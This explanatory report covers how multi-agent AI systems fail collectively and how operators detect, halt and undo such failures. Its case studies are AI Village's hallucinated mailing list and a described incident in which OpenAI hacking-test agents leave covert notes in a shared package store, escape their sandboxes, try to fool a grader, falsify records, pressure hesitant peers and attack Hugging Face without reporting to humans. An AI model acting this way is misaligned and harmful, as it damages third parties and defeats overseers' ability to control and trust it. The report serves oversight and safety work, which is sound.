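# How multi-agent AI systems can detect, stop and reverse their collective failures

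## What is a collective failure of AI agents, and what does correcting one involve?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step, acts through software tools such as a browser or an email account, observes the result and plans again. These verbs describe patterns in the software's output and don't imply understanding or intent. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they affect one another through messages, shared files, shared memory or a common environment such as a marketplace. Each agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. A collective failure, or emergent failure, is a harmful outcome that arises from the agents' interaction and that testing each agent separately would not reveal. Correcting one involves detecting it, stopping it, undoing its effects and changing what caused it.

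### The list that did not exist

In the spring of 2025, AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, was running a public experiment named AI Village. Its four agents at the time ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, o3 from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Each agent had its own computer and wrote its own memory, and they shared a group chat that visitors could join. They worked two hours a day toward the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person.

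AI Village's own account, *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, reports that o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people when the agents began looking for guests, and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, even though several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with a list of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet's version added three venues, and o3 eventually added some San Francisco media outlets.

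AI Digest's timeline of the same weeks, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, adds that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A program computes such a hash from a file's contents, so there was nothing to compute these from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* puts the wasted time at more than eight hours, which fits four days at two hours a day.

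o3's initial error was an ordinary hallucination, a fluent false statement of the kind any language model can produce. The error became collective when Sonnet made the file. Had Sonnet answered that it could find no list, o3's claim would have remained one agent's unsupported statement in the chat, and the others could have doubted it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, points out that every agent that came across the file took its existence as proof that the list was real. The error could therefore spread without further messages. The file also separated the claim from its author, since nothing about it showed who had made it or from what.

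Humans posted their corrections in the chat but didn't change the file or the agents' memories. On day 73, an organiser told the agents that some sign-up responses they remembered losing had never existed either. He thought one agent had hallucinated the responses and "then you all recorded it to your memory". According to AI Digest, the agents were already referring to the 93-person list on day 63, which suggests that such false memories lasted longer than the four days of searching.

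Asterisk's essay *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains how agents can come to treat a remembered claim as fact. Within a session, an agent can check a claim against the log of its own actions. But agents periodically summarise their memories, and after enough summaries only the conclusion is left, which the next agent takes as given.

AI Digest blames sycophantic agreement, the tendency of language models to go along with whoever is addressing them. That may explain how the false list spread, but not why the search went on, since agreeable agents should also have yielded to the people who corrected them. In the same weeks, Gemini emailed the other agents one of the images it had made for the story, and they all ignored it. AI Village writes that the team is still exploring why some information enters the agents' collective memory and some does not.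 Benchmarks of conformity are little help here because, as Reid and colleagues note, they measure how readily an agent switches to a wrong answer, not how firmly it holds that answer afterwards.

### Why testing each agent is not enough

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal description that makes the definition of collective failure more exact. Each agent has a policy, a rule that turns its history into probabilities over its next actions. The history contains the agent's observations, its actions and the messages it has received. Because other agents' messages are part of the history, the same policy can behave well with some agents and badly with others. Testing the agent alone covers only histories in which those messages are missing or were written by the tester.

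The same framework separates each agent's own objective, *u*<sub>i</sub>, from an objective for the system as a whole, *U*<sub>sys</sub>. Even if every agent does well on its own objective, the system may do badly on *U*<sub>sys</sub>. An earlier Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), makes this point about safety: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

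The boundary between individual and collective failures is not sharp. A test of o3 alone would probably have shown that it makes things up, and a test of Sonnet might have shown that it follows odd instructions too literally. Neither test would have predicted that four agents would spend four days searching. In many collective failures, including this one, an individual fault starts the problem and the group makes it worse, but some involve no individual fault.

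### Five kinds of collective failure

In a cascade, an error passes from agent to agent because each accepts the previous one's output. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline in which one agent plans, a second carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. A flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. A cascade dies out when the group corrects errors faster than it passes them on.

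False consensus is agreement on a wrong answer. It does the most damage when a designer has several agents vote or debate and treats their agreement as evidence. Agents that share a model or a training history tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Discussion can also produce false consensus. Huang and colleagues ran repeated debates under a moderator who initially disagreed with the majority, and the majority's view still prevailed as the rounds went on.

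Agents' shared understanding can also change gradually, without an initial error or a decision to change it. For example, a team of agents that handles complaints might mark a case "resolved" once the customer confirms it. One agent begins to use the label for customers who have stopped replying, and others copy the usage from the shared record. After some weeks, the figure for resolved cases that the principal sees no longer means what it did, even though each agent reasoned correctly from the records it had.

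Agents with separate interests can settle into a harmful equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its behaviour if the others keep theirs the same. Collusion is the best-known case. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, seller agents with no explicit way to coordinate still ended up keeping prices high. Another case is the exhaustion of a shared resource. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent does its own task better by spending freely, so the pool runs out well before it resets and all the tasks stall, including those of agents that spent little. Piatti and colleagues found the same result in simulated fisheries and pastures. Under neutral instructions, the agents quickly used up the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available.

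Finally, agents may coordinate without authorisation, organising themselves for a purpose that no principal gave them. In January 2026, the agents of AI Village had the goal of electing a leader, but those running on OpenAI's GPT models formed an infrastructure team for the election instead. That did little harm, but AI Village compares it with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, which had no authorised way to communicate, left notes for one another and took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. Collusion can arise among agents that only watch each other's prices, whereas agents that coordinate in this way divide up work towards a common goal.

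These kinds of failure can overlap. Reid and colleagues interpret the contact list as a cascade that turned into drift. In their view, agents passed along one fabrication, which then became a convention that the group defended against correction. Such failures can happen, but how often they happen in ordinary use is much less certain. Huang and colleagues tested 15 simulated scenarios whose rules and incentives they set themselves. The failures recurred across repeated trials without any instruction to produce them, but a simulation cannot show how often they occur in real offices.

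### The four steps of correction

Many multi-agent systems are designed without a way to correct failures. Huang and colleagues found that agents with fixed roles kept performing them after circumstances had changed, because the system had no loop in which to pause, ask for clarification, arbitrate or replan. To correct such a system, someone has to build in that loop or intervene from outside.

Noticing a collective failure requires checking the group against something it did not produce, because agents that share a false premise will confirm it for one another. Reviewers also have little time. When agents act faster than people can review their actions, a condition called oversight saturation, reviewers tire and begin to approve by reflex. Detecting a failure also achieves little unless someone can act on it. People in the AI Village chat noticed the problem during the search, but the search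 continued because nobody stopped the agents.

A halt prevents the harm from growing. Containment is the narrower aim of stopping a failure from spreading, without yet undoing it. To halt a group, an operator needs an alarm precise enough to identify the agents involved and a full list of what is running. The list matters because if someone shuts down a supervising agent, the sub-agents it launched may carry on unseen. After a halt, agents that resume with the same files and memories will probably repeat the failure.

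An operator can undo a failure in two ways. A rollback returns the system to a checkpoint, which is a state saved earlier. If an action has already reached the outside world, as a payment or an email has, the operator can only compensate for it with a new action that offsets it, such as a refund. The operator should halt the agents before doing either, because agents that are still working can recreate what was just erased, as Opus tried to do from its mailbox. The operator must also know when the error entered the system, because a checkpoint saved after Sonnet created its file would restore that file.

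The remaining step is to change the cause, which requires records of what each agent did and what it had read. An operator who rolls back everything, including the logs, destroys this evidence. Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways the search for a cause can fail. The records may be incomplete, they may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. They call this last case diffuse causation. Better record-keeping helps with the first two, but under diffuse causation an investigator can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a group.

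### Why removing one agent may change little

AI Village eventually banned o3, after the agent had been spreading hallucinated information for months. Reid and colleagues call the ban a genuine remedy that came after the damage. It removed a frequent source of hallucinations. But banning o3 in the middle of the four-day search would probably not have ended the search, because the file would have stayed in the shared folder and the other three agents would have kept their notes about it.

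Replacing an agent has a similar weakness. A new agent on the same model has the same blind spots, and one on a different model still reads the old files. Using different models gives some protection, but the Village agents came from three companies and the false list still reached all of them.

A harmful equilibrium may have no faulty agent to remove. If one of several sellers that keep prices high is replaced, the new seller faces the same incentives. Changing one agent so that it shows restraint can even hurt its owner, because the other agents will take the share of the common resource that it leaves. Huang and colleagues tried warnings and instructions to behave fairly, and found them often insufficient when agents still gained from exploitation and nothing in the environment enforced the rule. Correcting such failures requires changing the price, the quota or the auditing.

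Repairing a single agent can still help. In Barrak's pipeline, so much depended on the initial plan that a more reliable planner would plausibly have prevented many of the failures. Repair works best when one agent keeps producing the error and its earlier output has not yet become part of files, memories or habits.

### Who is in a position to correct

The power to take these steps depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

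Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, as a company does with its internal help desk. It can stop all of them, read all the logs and clear every shared folder. Under federated governance, several organisations place their agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, as when retailers' pricing agents compete in one online marketplace. Each retailer governs its own agents and the marketplace can suspend a participant, but no retailer can read another's logs or cancel on its own a deal that the other side has already acted on. In open environments, agents interact over public infrastructure and no one governs the whole. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. An organisation in an open environment can restrict its own agents, treat all others as untrusted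 and join voluntary standards, but it cannot stop everyone else's agents.

Owners can be wrong about which setting they are in. A firm that runs its own customer-service agents may assume it governs the whole system, but a customer may use their own agent to request a refund, and the firm doesn't govern that agent.

Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with companies in mid-2026 that businesses still seldom connect agents to one another on purpose, apart from coding tools that launch several workers in parallel. More often, different employees' agents meet by accident in shared documents, calendars and code, which is how the contact list spread. AI Village also belonged to the easiest of the three settings, because one non-profit ran all four agents and the platform they ran on. Its staff could presumably have deleted the file and cleared the agents' memories on the first day,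 although people running an experiment have reason to wait and watch.

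## What happened when a real group of agents had to be stopped?

Like the non-profit behind AI Village, OpenAI ran every agent in the group it had to stop in the summer of 2026. It owned the models, the computers they ran on and the logs of what they did. Even so, its staff didn't begin to shut the group down until 68 days after an agent left the first note for other agents. By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

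On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report with a chronology that times some events to the minute. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

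Most of the agents involved were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for these runs to find out the most its models could do. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no open internet connection and no contact with the other agents. But they all fetched software packages from one internal store, a product called Artifactory, which became their shared memory.

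### From the first note to the outage

An agent left the first note on 12 May, during a training run before the hacking tests. It needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a message in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It could write there without breaking in because OpenAI had given its agents a shared login. From the next day on, other agents found such notes and added their own. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known. The agent had written the idea down in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before it acts, but at that time OpenAI monitored such text mainly in internal coding tools and less closely in research runs.

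On 26 May agents reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes. Around that date an internal team, the first people who could have asked for a halt, saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI staff saw the board more than once and decided not to interfere, stop the work or tell their superiors. OpenAI itself says only that the team observed the activity, not whether anyone considered a halt.

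A month later, on 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package store. The next day a security tool raised a proper alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly concluded that the scanning came from an ExploitGym run and that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff could have recommended a halt, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Perhaps the activity looked normal to them, since a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce behaviour that resembles hacking.

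The agents controlled the store for another week, until their traffic crashed it late on 4 July. On 5 July responders investigating the outage found a user account that no employee had created and other signs of an administrator-level takeover. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they had a rebuilt store running, without the shared login and with the known weaknesses blocked. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's maker.

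The rebuild also wiped the message board, though nobody had planned that. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a side effect and adds that the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or its significance. One team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. That information had not reached the people who decided what to repair, and they repaired a software flaw.

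### Why the board came back

The repair fixed the flaw it addressed. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet by a different route, and by that evening agents were writing to one another again, using a method that the repair had not covered. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

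The conditions that had produced the first board were still in place. The agents shared one store, and many had tasks they could not do. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to start probing their surroundings and find the board.

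Another, less visible cause was the research model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board existed. The company thinks its models learned to cooperate in exercises with an official collaboration tool, carried the habit to improvised channels and then received rewards for it in training. In one training run that contributed to this model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply.

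The agents of 8 July had no old messages to read, unlike the agents in AI Village, which still had their old files and notes. If OpenAI is right about the training, the tendency to look for such a channel was in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so rebuilding a package store would not remove it.

### What the group did between 8 and 13 July

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main board in this period and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also offers GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, but with safeguards that these runs lacked.

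The agents spent much of their effort trying to get around a check that did not exist. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to compute the flags directly. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would inspect their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test did not do this, so an agent could have passed by submitting the computed flag. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the grader. Some falsified records of their own actions, in what the investigators judged to be small trials. The attack on Hugging Face began mainly as a search for clues about how the grader worked.

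The agents had difficulty correcting this false consensus because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. No agent could submit a computed flag and then report that it had passed. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might reveal something about the grader to the others. One experiment recovered the beginning of the command that started the grader, but this did not settle the question.

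On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins that had leaked onto the internet, and posted them. At 04:38 on 11 July agents extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's production servers for the first time, and by 05:04 the live credentials were on the board for any agent to use. The share of the board's agents that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. By 13 July the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

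The group had coordinators but did not depend on any one of them. An agent with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and when Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. By 11 July its share had fallen to about 5% as other agents took over coordinating the attack, so removing it that morning would probably have changed little.

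These findings rest on unusually good access. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They had an archive of the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, which they estimate covers a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential details. The agreed scope excluded the company's response, its safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and everything after 13 July. The investigators also write that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

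A bigger weakness is that no human could read all the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and the investigators could check only part of their work. Those agents made errors that nobody caught for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them. The number of messages is more reliable than any statement about why the agents in the transcripts acted as they did, because it rests largely on text searches.

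### Objections inside the group

Many agents noted in their reasoning that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but few acted on this. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

One agent concluded that another was uploading malicious datasets and refused to take part. Its refusal had no effect on the other agents, which could still use everything on the board. A different agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It judged the ethical risk too great and left the machines alone, but kept using its stolen credentials.

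In the clearest case of one agent stopping another, an agent had found login details for an email account on a machine that the group had hijacked. It considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. In its reasoning, the first agent called the objector 38148C. An agent listed as 38148c had found the Hugging Face logins and developed the first successful attack on the company's servers. If the two are the same, the agent that objected to deceiving a person was also one of the main contributors to the attack on the servers.

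The agents also posted HOLD, STOP and VETO to keep from interfering with one another's work, and they often complied. OpenAI describes an agent that asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy data out of Hugging Face, and the others waited, which helped the attack. Nothing enforced these signals, and in another message an agent complained that a peer had ignored its requests to pause.

One agent treated silence as consent when it announced a step with higher stakes than usual, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Agents also put pressure on those that hesitated. When one paused and wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, another posted GO with a six-minute deadline. A third agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but then overrode the objection in its own reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it.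 We should continue."

An agent's objection could have stopped the whole group only if the other agents had treated it as binding, and no agent had the authority to make them do so. OpenAI had that authority, but the agents almost never considered telling OpenAI. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent thought about alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and none in which an agent tried.

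The agents had different reasons for not reporting to a person, according to the agent that analysed these cases. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some turned to the board as if it were the responsible authority. One of these had seen a private key in the logs, presumably because of something another agent had done, and posted a call for urgent containment to the agents that were sharing stolen credentials. A visible channel to a human might have helped agents that saw no way to report, but it would have done less for an agent that thought reporting was not its task.

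### How two companies found the same attack

The largest reduction in the group came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process killed them but do not know which one. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and at least two decided to wait until access returned.

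Hugging Face first noticed the attack because of a large number of simultaneous attempts, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report on a talk by the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf. Some of the attempts looked clumsy, but they ran in parallel in a way that did not fit an ordinary human attacker. When the security team tried to analyse the attack with closed AI models, the models' safety restrictions blocked the work, and the team had to switch to an open model that it could adapt.

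Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not switch them off. OpenAI, which could, did not know that they had attacked anyone. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had not identified OpenAI's agents as the source. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took over a machine in the cluster that ran the store. On the same day, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and nobody had removed, and used them to regain administrator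 access.

The connection between the two investigations emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had kept on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins during its own response and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

Shutting everything down took until the end of July. On 20 July responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload of the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which had carried little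 traffic and had been missed in the earlier count.

### Would an earlier alarm have helped?

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of chains of thought to training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models. It claims that the current system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not test this claim because OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope of their work. OpenAI also used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors it used to search its old records. If the deployed monitor benefited from the same work, this incident is an easier test for it than a new one would be.

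Although an extra day's warning would have been useful, OpenAI had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The responders understood what they were looking at but had no rule requiring them to stop.

OpenAI's new procedure sets two separate 30-minute limits. The first is a target for the system to notify security and research staff after a monitor detects something worrying. For the most severe alerts, such as the violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment. Under the second limit, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

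In June the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to end it. Under the new rule, a run is stopped in a severe case unless somebody shows that the alarm is false. Staff no longer have to judge how dangerous a genuine alarm is before they act, which is the judgement they got wrong on 27 June.

If the rule had applied on 19 July, and the notification and the decision had each taken the full half hour, the pause would have come at 13:03. OpenAI's chronology places the theft of the 956 secrets at 14:43, so the pause would have prevented it. On 11 July, however, the stolen credentials were on the board only 26 minutes after the first leak from Hugging Face's servers. Half an hour is a short time for a group of people on call, but agents can do lasting damage within it.

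The rule also may not have applied to the alarms of 27 June and 19 July. OpenAI describes it in connection with its chain-of-thought monitors, but both alarms came from a cybersecurity tool that watched systems and accounts, and alerts of that kind may fall under a different procedure.

The rule still depends on staff responding when they are paged. As of 26 August, OpenAI was working on infrastructure that would automatically terminate an evaluation if the paged staff did not respond within a short time. It was also developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type of test. Another measure in development was a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI also planned to settle who has the authority to order a pause.

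## How can anyone tell that a group has gone wrong, and is a correct alarm enough?

OpenAI's new rule gives staff 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false. Whether they can depends on what the system has recorded. Ordinary logs often cover each agent's actions but leave out what passed between agents.

### What has to be recorded

Every running copy of an agent needs its own identity. A company may run hundreds of copies of one design, and if the log records only the model or a shared account, an investigator cannot tell which copy acted. Reid and colleagues recommend a persistent identifier for each copy, linked to a named person who is accountable for it. They advise against arrangements like the shared login that OpenAI's agents used for the package store.

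The log also has to track work as it passes between agents, including messages, intermediate results and changes to shared files. Reid and colleagues suggest recording what the receiving agent inferred as well as what it received. In their invented example, a chatbot passes on an employee's request for a trip to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A record of that inference would show why the agent chose the airport, which the messages alone would not.

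Shared files need a label showing who made them and on what evidence. With such a label, the agents in AI Village could have distinguished Sonnet's empty file from a list that someone had found. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that claims in an agent's memory need the same kind of label. They describe an online auction in which agents controlled by the seller bid and comment until a buyer concludes that the item must be scarce. The buyer has learned nothing new about the item and is relying on the agreement of many apparently independent participants. A record of where each claim came from would show that the seller controls these participants.

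Finally, an overseer needs a graph of which agents inform which others. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) points out that monitoring each part of a system separately can hide anomalies that span several parts. Suppose twenty agents each retry slightly more tasks than usual. Each agent's retry count looks normal, but the graph may show that all twenty read the same file.

These records are hardest to assemble when the agents belong to different organisations, because each organisation keeps its own logs and nothing links them. Reid and colleagues propose shared identities and a log that reveals tampering, in which every participant signs the entries about its own agents. Signing commits the participant to the accuracy of the entry, though it does not prove that the action took place.

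Monitoring can also damage the records it relies on. If developers train agents on a monitor's scores, the agents may learn to word their messages so that the monitor detects nothing. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping those scores out of training.

### A right answer can hide a broken group

Even a full log is of little use without a statement of what should have happened. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) provides such statements in four diagnostic contracts. Each contract covers one rule for how agents share information and act on it, defines what breaks that rule, and names the records that can establish a breach.

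| What the contract checks | What counts as a violation | The record that can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the information reach the right agent? | Something the agent needed is missing from its input | The input that the agent actually received |
| Was the evidence admitted and counted correctly? | Unverified reports are accepted, or copies of one report count as several | The admission decision and the origin of each report |
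| Was accepted information kept? | A relevant item is lost, out of date or overwritten | The shared state before and after the update |
| Was the decision carried out? | A correct decision does not become a valid action | The submitted action and its receipt |

In one of Han's test runs, a team of agents had to choose between two verdicts, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports, each with a weight of 2, supported BETA. Two reports with a weight of 3 each supported DELTA, but both were copies of a single news-agency story, and the rule was to count such copies once. BETA should therefore have won by 4 to 3. The step that admits reports counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by 6 to 4. The team still answered BETA, because the agent that combined the reports had the same rule in its instructions and merged the copies itself.

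An operator who investigates only wrong answers would never look at this run, so the faulty step would remain until a combining agent failed to compensate for it.

A contract can return three verdicts. A violation is "supported" if every run that could have produced the available records broke the rule, "ruled out" if none of them did, and "unknown" if only some did. In the example, the violation is supported if the admission log shows that both copies were accepted as separate reports, and ruled out if it shows that they were merged. The public transcript alone fits both cases, so the right verdict from it is "unknown".

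Removing a record can only enlarge the set of runs that might have taken place. If every run in the larger set broke the rule, so did every run in the smaller one. Losing evidence can therefore turn a firm verdict into "unknown" but can never reverse it. A simple test of an investigator, whether a person or a program, is to remove records and see whether the verdict flips.

### How the contracts performed

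Han tested the contracts on teams of five agents, in which three supplied reports, one combined them and one submitted the decision. Because the language models would have written different reports in a second run, rerunning a team with a broken rule would not have isolated the rule's effect. Han therefore froze each run just before the rule applied and continued it three times, once unchanged, once with the rule broken and once with the rule restored. Testing 72 problems on four software frameworks produced 288 runs with a broken rule, 72 for each contract.

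When the teams miscounted or wrongly admitted evidence, they still gave the right answer in 43 of 72 runs. Most of the other runs failed because an agent reached its output length limit, and with a higher limit 58 of the 72 were right. Breaking any of the other three rules always produced a wrong answer, but Han had designed those tests so that the teams could not reach the right one. The experiment proves that a team can break a rule and still answer correctly, but it does not measure how often this happens in systems that companies use.

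A language model then had to identify which rule had been broken. From the agents' public messages and final action, it found 26.4% of the violations, almost all of them failed actions. With the frameworks' internal records, it found 63.2%, including every case of missing information, but it still missed most errors in admitting or keeping evidence.

The same model did much better when Han gave it only the records that each contract uses, and identified every violation. When Han deleted the decisive records, however, it still gave a firm verdict in 576 of 768 cases where the only correct answer was "unknown". Spelling out the contracts in the prompt cut these firm verdicts to 53 of 533. But with that prompt the model returned a usable answer for only 78% of the material, and the comparison is inconclusive by the standard Han had set in advance.

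The improved prompt also worked less well on Co-STORM, a system that other developers had built. After Han removed irrelevant records, the model kept its verdict in all 287 usable cases on Han's own problems, but in only 13 of 28 on Co-STORM. The tasks differed too, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but an operator would have to retest such a diagnoser on their own system.

An operator would also have to set up the logging in advance. Han checked 156 published records of multi-agent runs, and none contained enough information to establish a violation of any of the four rules. Nine had enough to rule out one narrow kind of delivery failure, but the other 147 did not have enough to rule out any violation.

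The contracts can detect only breaches of stated rules. If a group has no rule that a contact list needs an outside source, it can preserve a false list unchanged and pass the check on stored information. Han also leaves out incentives, so sellers' agents that settle on high prices would break none of the four rules.

### When no single agent is to blame

Once an investigator knows that something went wrong, the next task is usually to find the agent and the step responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition of a decisive error, which is a step whose correction would have made the run succeed. A failed run may contain several such errors, and the paper follows existing benchmarks in taking the earliest.

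Suppose a planning agent gets a delivery date wrong and a checking agent approves the plan. Correcting either step would have saved the delivery, so under the convention the planner, whose error came first, is at fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for assigning blame, instead assigns the failure to the checking agent if it had an explicit duty to catch such errors, because the run could still be saved until that agent missed its chance. The two rules can therefore identify different culprits from the same log, and choosing between them requires deciding who was responsible for what. *ASCon* (2026) avoids the choice by returning a set of faulty agents, each with its faulty steps and the kinds of failure involved.

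In other cases no step meets the definition. If ten agents share a daily pool of 100 credits and each tries to spend 15, they need 150 in total and the pool runs out. Even if one agent spent nothing, the other nine would still need 135. Correcting any single agent would not prevent the failure, so by this definition none of them caused it, even though they caused it together. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of diffuse causation.

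Testing a suspected cause is also harder than the definition suggests, because language models do not produce the same output every time. If an investigator corrects the step and the continued run succeeds, it might also have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction. The investigator therefore needs to repeat the run many times with and without the correction.

Reid and colleagues recommend deciding before any failure who is accountable for each part of the system, for instance the owner of the credit pool. That person has to repair the system even if the investigation never identifies a decisive step.

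### Why reviewers stop noticing

Even good records need someone with time to read them. If 40 agents each request approval every ten minutes, one reviewer receives 240 requests an hour and has 15 seconds for each, without a break. Under this overload, called oversight saturation, reviewers approve requests by reflex. According to Reid and colleagues, they also come to trust the automated output, stop forming their own view of the task, and may eventually lose the skill to judge the work at all. The problem can go unnoticed for a long time because a reviewer who approves everything looks efficient until a serious error occurs.

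An organisation can limit human reviewers' workload by letting automated rules handle minor, reversible actions and sending people only those that are irreversible, unusual or costly. Reid and colleagues also propose a maximum workload for each reviewer, beyond which the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. They suggest reserving some decisions entirely for humans so that reviewers keep the skill they need.

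An organisation can test whether reviewers are still reading requests by planting errors among them and counting how many the reviewers catch. It can invent the errors, in which case it already knows the right answers, or replay earlier near misses. Before a replay, it has people examine the material with as much time as they need, then compares their findings with what reviewers catch at normal speed. If unhurried reviewers find 45 of 50 errors and reviewers on an ordinary shift find 20, workload probably explains most of the difference. The organisation must intercept the planted actions before any agent carries them out.

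Such a test measures only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to plant. Planting a single absurd payment request shows whether reviewers read individual requests, but not whether they would notice twenty individually acceptable requests that together empty a shared budget. To test for that, the organisation would have to spread an error over several agents' requests. Reid and colleagues suggest a related exercise in which reviewers work out from a finished piece of work what happened and where someone could have intervened. The organisation then measures how accurate they are, how long they take and which handoffs they miss.

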